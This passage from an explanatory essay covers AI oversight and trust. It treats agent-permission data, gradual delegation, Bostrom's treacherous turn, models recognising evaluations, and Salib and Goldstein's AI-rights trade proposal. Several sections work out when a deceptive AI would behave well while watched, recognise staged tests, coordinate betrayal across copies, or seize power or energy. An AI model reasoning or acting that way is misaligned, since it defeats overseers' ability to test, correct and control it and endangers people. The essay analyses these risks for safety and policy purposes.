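That answers the objection for small companies but not for successful ones. A growing developer would come under the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders, and it would have less money than they do to spend on compliance. Much also depends on what the law allows states to do. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin believed it set a very high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. By contrast, Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should mainly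 set a minimum, that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued.

He also wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

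## Giving an AI system more authority step by step

Even if a law lets officials block dangerous models, users and firms will have to decide how much the remaining ones may do unsupervised. A company might first let an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages, read its files, and later let it change them. The company is then like the principal in Hua and Watson's model, who sets the stakes without knowing the agent's character. Watching the agent at low stakes seems a sensible way to learn about it, though a system that would misuse greater authority may have reason to behave well until it has that authority.

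### How users extend an agent's permissions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, though they could let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it fewer than 50 times gave it blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They checked fewer actions in advance and stepped in when something seemed to be going wrong.

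Approving every step takes time, and good results make the checks seem less necessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust was increasing along with the system's abilities. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it, which may explain some of the difference between new and experienced users.

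Users did not always watch carefully before they gave up control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

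Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for most users. New users therefore start by giving the agent a freedom that earlier users often gave it only after using it for a while.

The testers' poor record also suggests that a low-stakes trial may reveal little about an agent. Suppose half of all agents are bad, and each bad one attempts one harmful action during its trial. If the user notices 13.6% of these attempts, a trial with no noticed attempts raises the chance that an agent is good from 50% to only 54%.

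### Why low early stakes discipline an agent

*Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov, 2021) studies a principal who decides in each of three periods whether to hire an agent. A good agent wants what the principal wants, while a bad agent prefers the same action whatever the circumstances, like a contractor who always recommends the most expensive repair. Good agents are so rare that the principal would not hire anyone if there were only one period.

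Repetition helps because a bad agent may act well to be hired again, which Baghirov, following the economist Stephen Morris, calls the discipline effect. If most of the stakes come in the first period, the agent has too little left to gain from a good reputation, and the effect disappears. The principal does best by starting with small stakes and raising them at a rate that leaves a bad agent indifferent, in each period, between protecting its reputation and doing what it prefers.

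A simpler example shows how much increasing authority gradually can help. Suppose the stakes of the three periods add up to 100. In each period, the principal gains the stakes if the agent works honestly and loses the same amount if the agent misuses its authority. A bad agent's payoffs are the reverse. The principal never rehires an agent that has misused its authority.

| Stakes in the three periods | Share of good agents needed for hiring to pay |
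|---|---|
| 100 in a single period | 50% |
| 33, 33, 33 | 25% |
| 14, 29, 57 | 12.5% |

With equal stakes, a bad agent misuses its authority immediately, because it would lose 33 by working honestly for one period and could gain only 33 in the next. On the rising path, it would end up with 14 whenever it misused its authority, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it misuses its authority at the start, the principal loses only 14. A steeper path would give it a reason to wait. If the stakes were 10, 20 and 70, a bad agent would gain 10 by misusing its authority immediately but 40 by working honestly for two periods first.

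Baghirov tested the theory in an online experiment, which a later version of the study, *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* (2021), also describes. One group of participants played with equal stakes, while in three others the stakes started small and rose at different speeds. Smaller starting stakes gave agents a stronger incentive to protect their reputation, and principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal.

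The discipline effect means that bad agents behave well for a time. This benefits a principal that can withstand the eventual betrayal, as an official can withstand losing the last year of a building project. But the better bad agents behave at first, the harder it is to distinguish them from good agents by their conduct.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most dangerous form of this problem, which he called the treacherous turn. An unfriendly AI system would cooperate while it was weak and strike once people could no longer stop it. Bostrom therefore objected to the idea of making AI safe by confining a system, observing it and releasing it only if it behaved well. He argued that friendly and unfriendly systems would both behave well in confinement, because both would need people to release them before they could pursue their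 goals.

The limit on how fast stakes can rise offers little protection against a very patient system. The limit is always lower than the rate at which the system discounts the future, and a very patient system discounts the future so little that it would wait through almost any increase before defecting. If it defected only after people had lost the power to punish it, the threat of ending cooperation would not deter it either.

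To expose a system that behaves well only while it waits for a better opportunity, developers could try staging a high-stakes opportunity that is actually harmless. This works only if the system cannot tell that it is a test. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites 2024 research which found that AI models may hide conflicting goals during tests. Developers and outside evaluators have since reported that newer models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and sometimes say so in their written reasoning. This ability makes good behaviour in a test less informative, though it does not prove that a model is waiting for a better opportunity.

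Staged opportunities to betray deter an AI system less if it can recognise them. Suppose a system has the same payoffs as the bad type in the earlier example of two partners, which could gain 20 by betraying its partner at full stakes or 10 by cooperating permanently. Developers stage three opportunities for every real one, and shut the system down if it takes a staged one. If the system can't tell them apart, each opportunity has a 25% chance of being real, so betrayal is worth 5 on average and the system does better to cooperate. If it recognises two out of three staged opportunities, the rest are as likely to be real as staged. Betrayal is then worth 10 on average, the same as cooperation, and any further improvement in recognition makes betrayal the better choice.

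### Whether a system would wait

Bostrom had in mind a system with stable goals that makes long plans. Current systems may not be like this. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and many agents remember nothing from one task to the next. However, a system can produce the same clean record without memory or a long-term plan, simply by behaving well whenever the stakes look low or someone seems to be watching.

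A system that does plan ahead may be replaced before the stakes are high. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company has good reason to replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if another system's goals overlap by 80%. A system that expects to be replaced has less reason to wait. In the same example, the speed limit for the bad type was 5% with a discount rate of 10% a year. The limit would rise to 105% if the bad type also expected to be replaced after a year on average.

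But frequent replacement also gives a well-behaved system less to lose. Permanent cooperation at full stakes would then be worth 0.9 instead of 10. The good type in the example could gain 5 by betrayal, so it would no longer have a reason to cooperate. A system also loses less by being replaced if its successor will have the same goals, because it can leave the betrayal to the successor.

A company may run thousands of copies of the same AI system, and a single copy that betrays too early could expose the rest. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that they all keep waiting is only 37%. But copies tend to make the same judgements, and if they can coordinate, they could all betray at the same time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI systems a right to reproduce.

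People can also study AI systems in ways that employers cannot study workers. They can put the same system in the same situation many times, read its written reasoning and look for signs of deception in its internal computations. None of these methods is conclusive yet, because written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer and researchers understand only part of what happens inside a model. But these methods may reveal something about how a system would behave at high stakes before anyone gives it real power.

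### Peace through many small trades

Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI system's goals conflict with people's and ask what could keep the peace anyway, so their approach does not rely on finding out whether the system is trustworthy. In their model, people can attack the AI by shutting it down or reprogramming it, and the AI can attack by permanently taking power from people. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides can play only once.

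A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted would not be enough either. It would benefit the AI and disadvantage people, so the AI would have reason to expect people to withdraw the right later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power, a trade small enough for a court to enforce. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

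This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would only increase the number of trades required. But if the discount factor δ from one trade to the next is below 0.9994, no number of trades is enough, because even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is less than 5,000. With one trade a day, the discount factor over a year has to be at least 0.80, which is not very demanding, but with one trade a month it has to be at least 0.993. The proposal therefore depends on frequent trade, though Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

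Small trades don't reduce the 5,000 that either side can gain by attacking at any point. They deter an attack only by making the future more valuable. A foreign firm's staged investment works differently, because it limits what the government can seize at any one time.

Even then, the two sides are in a stag hunt, so each still has to trust the other. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, each should choose peace only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous, when people could still make them work for nothing. People would then be giving something up, which would be a more convincing sign that they intended to cooperate.

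### When the systems outgrow the bargain

Future cooperation with people is valuable to an AI only while they have something to offer it. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if AI became better than them at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return she could prepare herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may do better to take the energy and let them starve.

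The AI must also stand to lose something in a conflict. It could use the money it earned from trade to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities. At some point it might be able to defeat people while losing almost nothing, and no court could then enforce a contract against it. Trade would have delayed the conflict until people were sure to lose.

Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require them to report how they use computing power. A system that owns property has something to lose if it breaks these rules. Salib and Goldstein also propose ways to deter an attack, such as an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips. The mechanism could be a deterrent even if it were not certain to work.

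These measures have to keep working as the systems improve. If both sides could see that only 1,000 worthwhile trades remained, those trades would be worth at most 3,000 to each side, less than the 5,000 from attacking immediately. People would have a particular reason to attack first because they would be the side losing power. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace, such as less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But neither group there was about to become far more powerful than the other.

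They conclude that the rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without them a moderately powerful AI would try to take over anyway. This follows from their assumption that peace without trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If people could control such an AI by other means, or choose not to build it, letting it accumulate wealth could create a danger they would otherwise have avoided.
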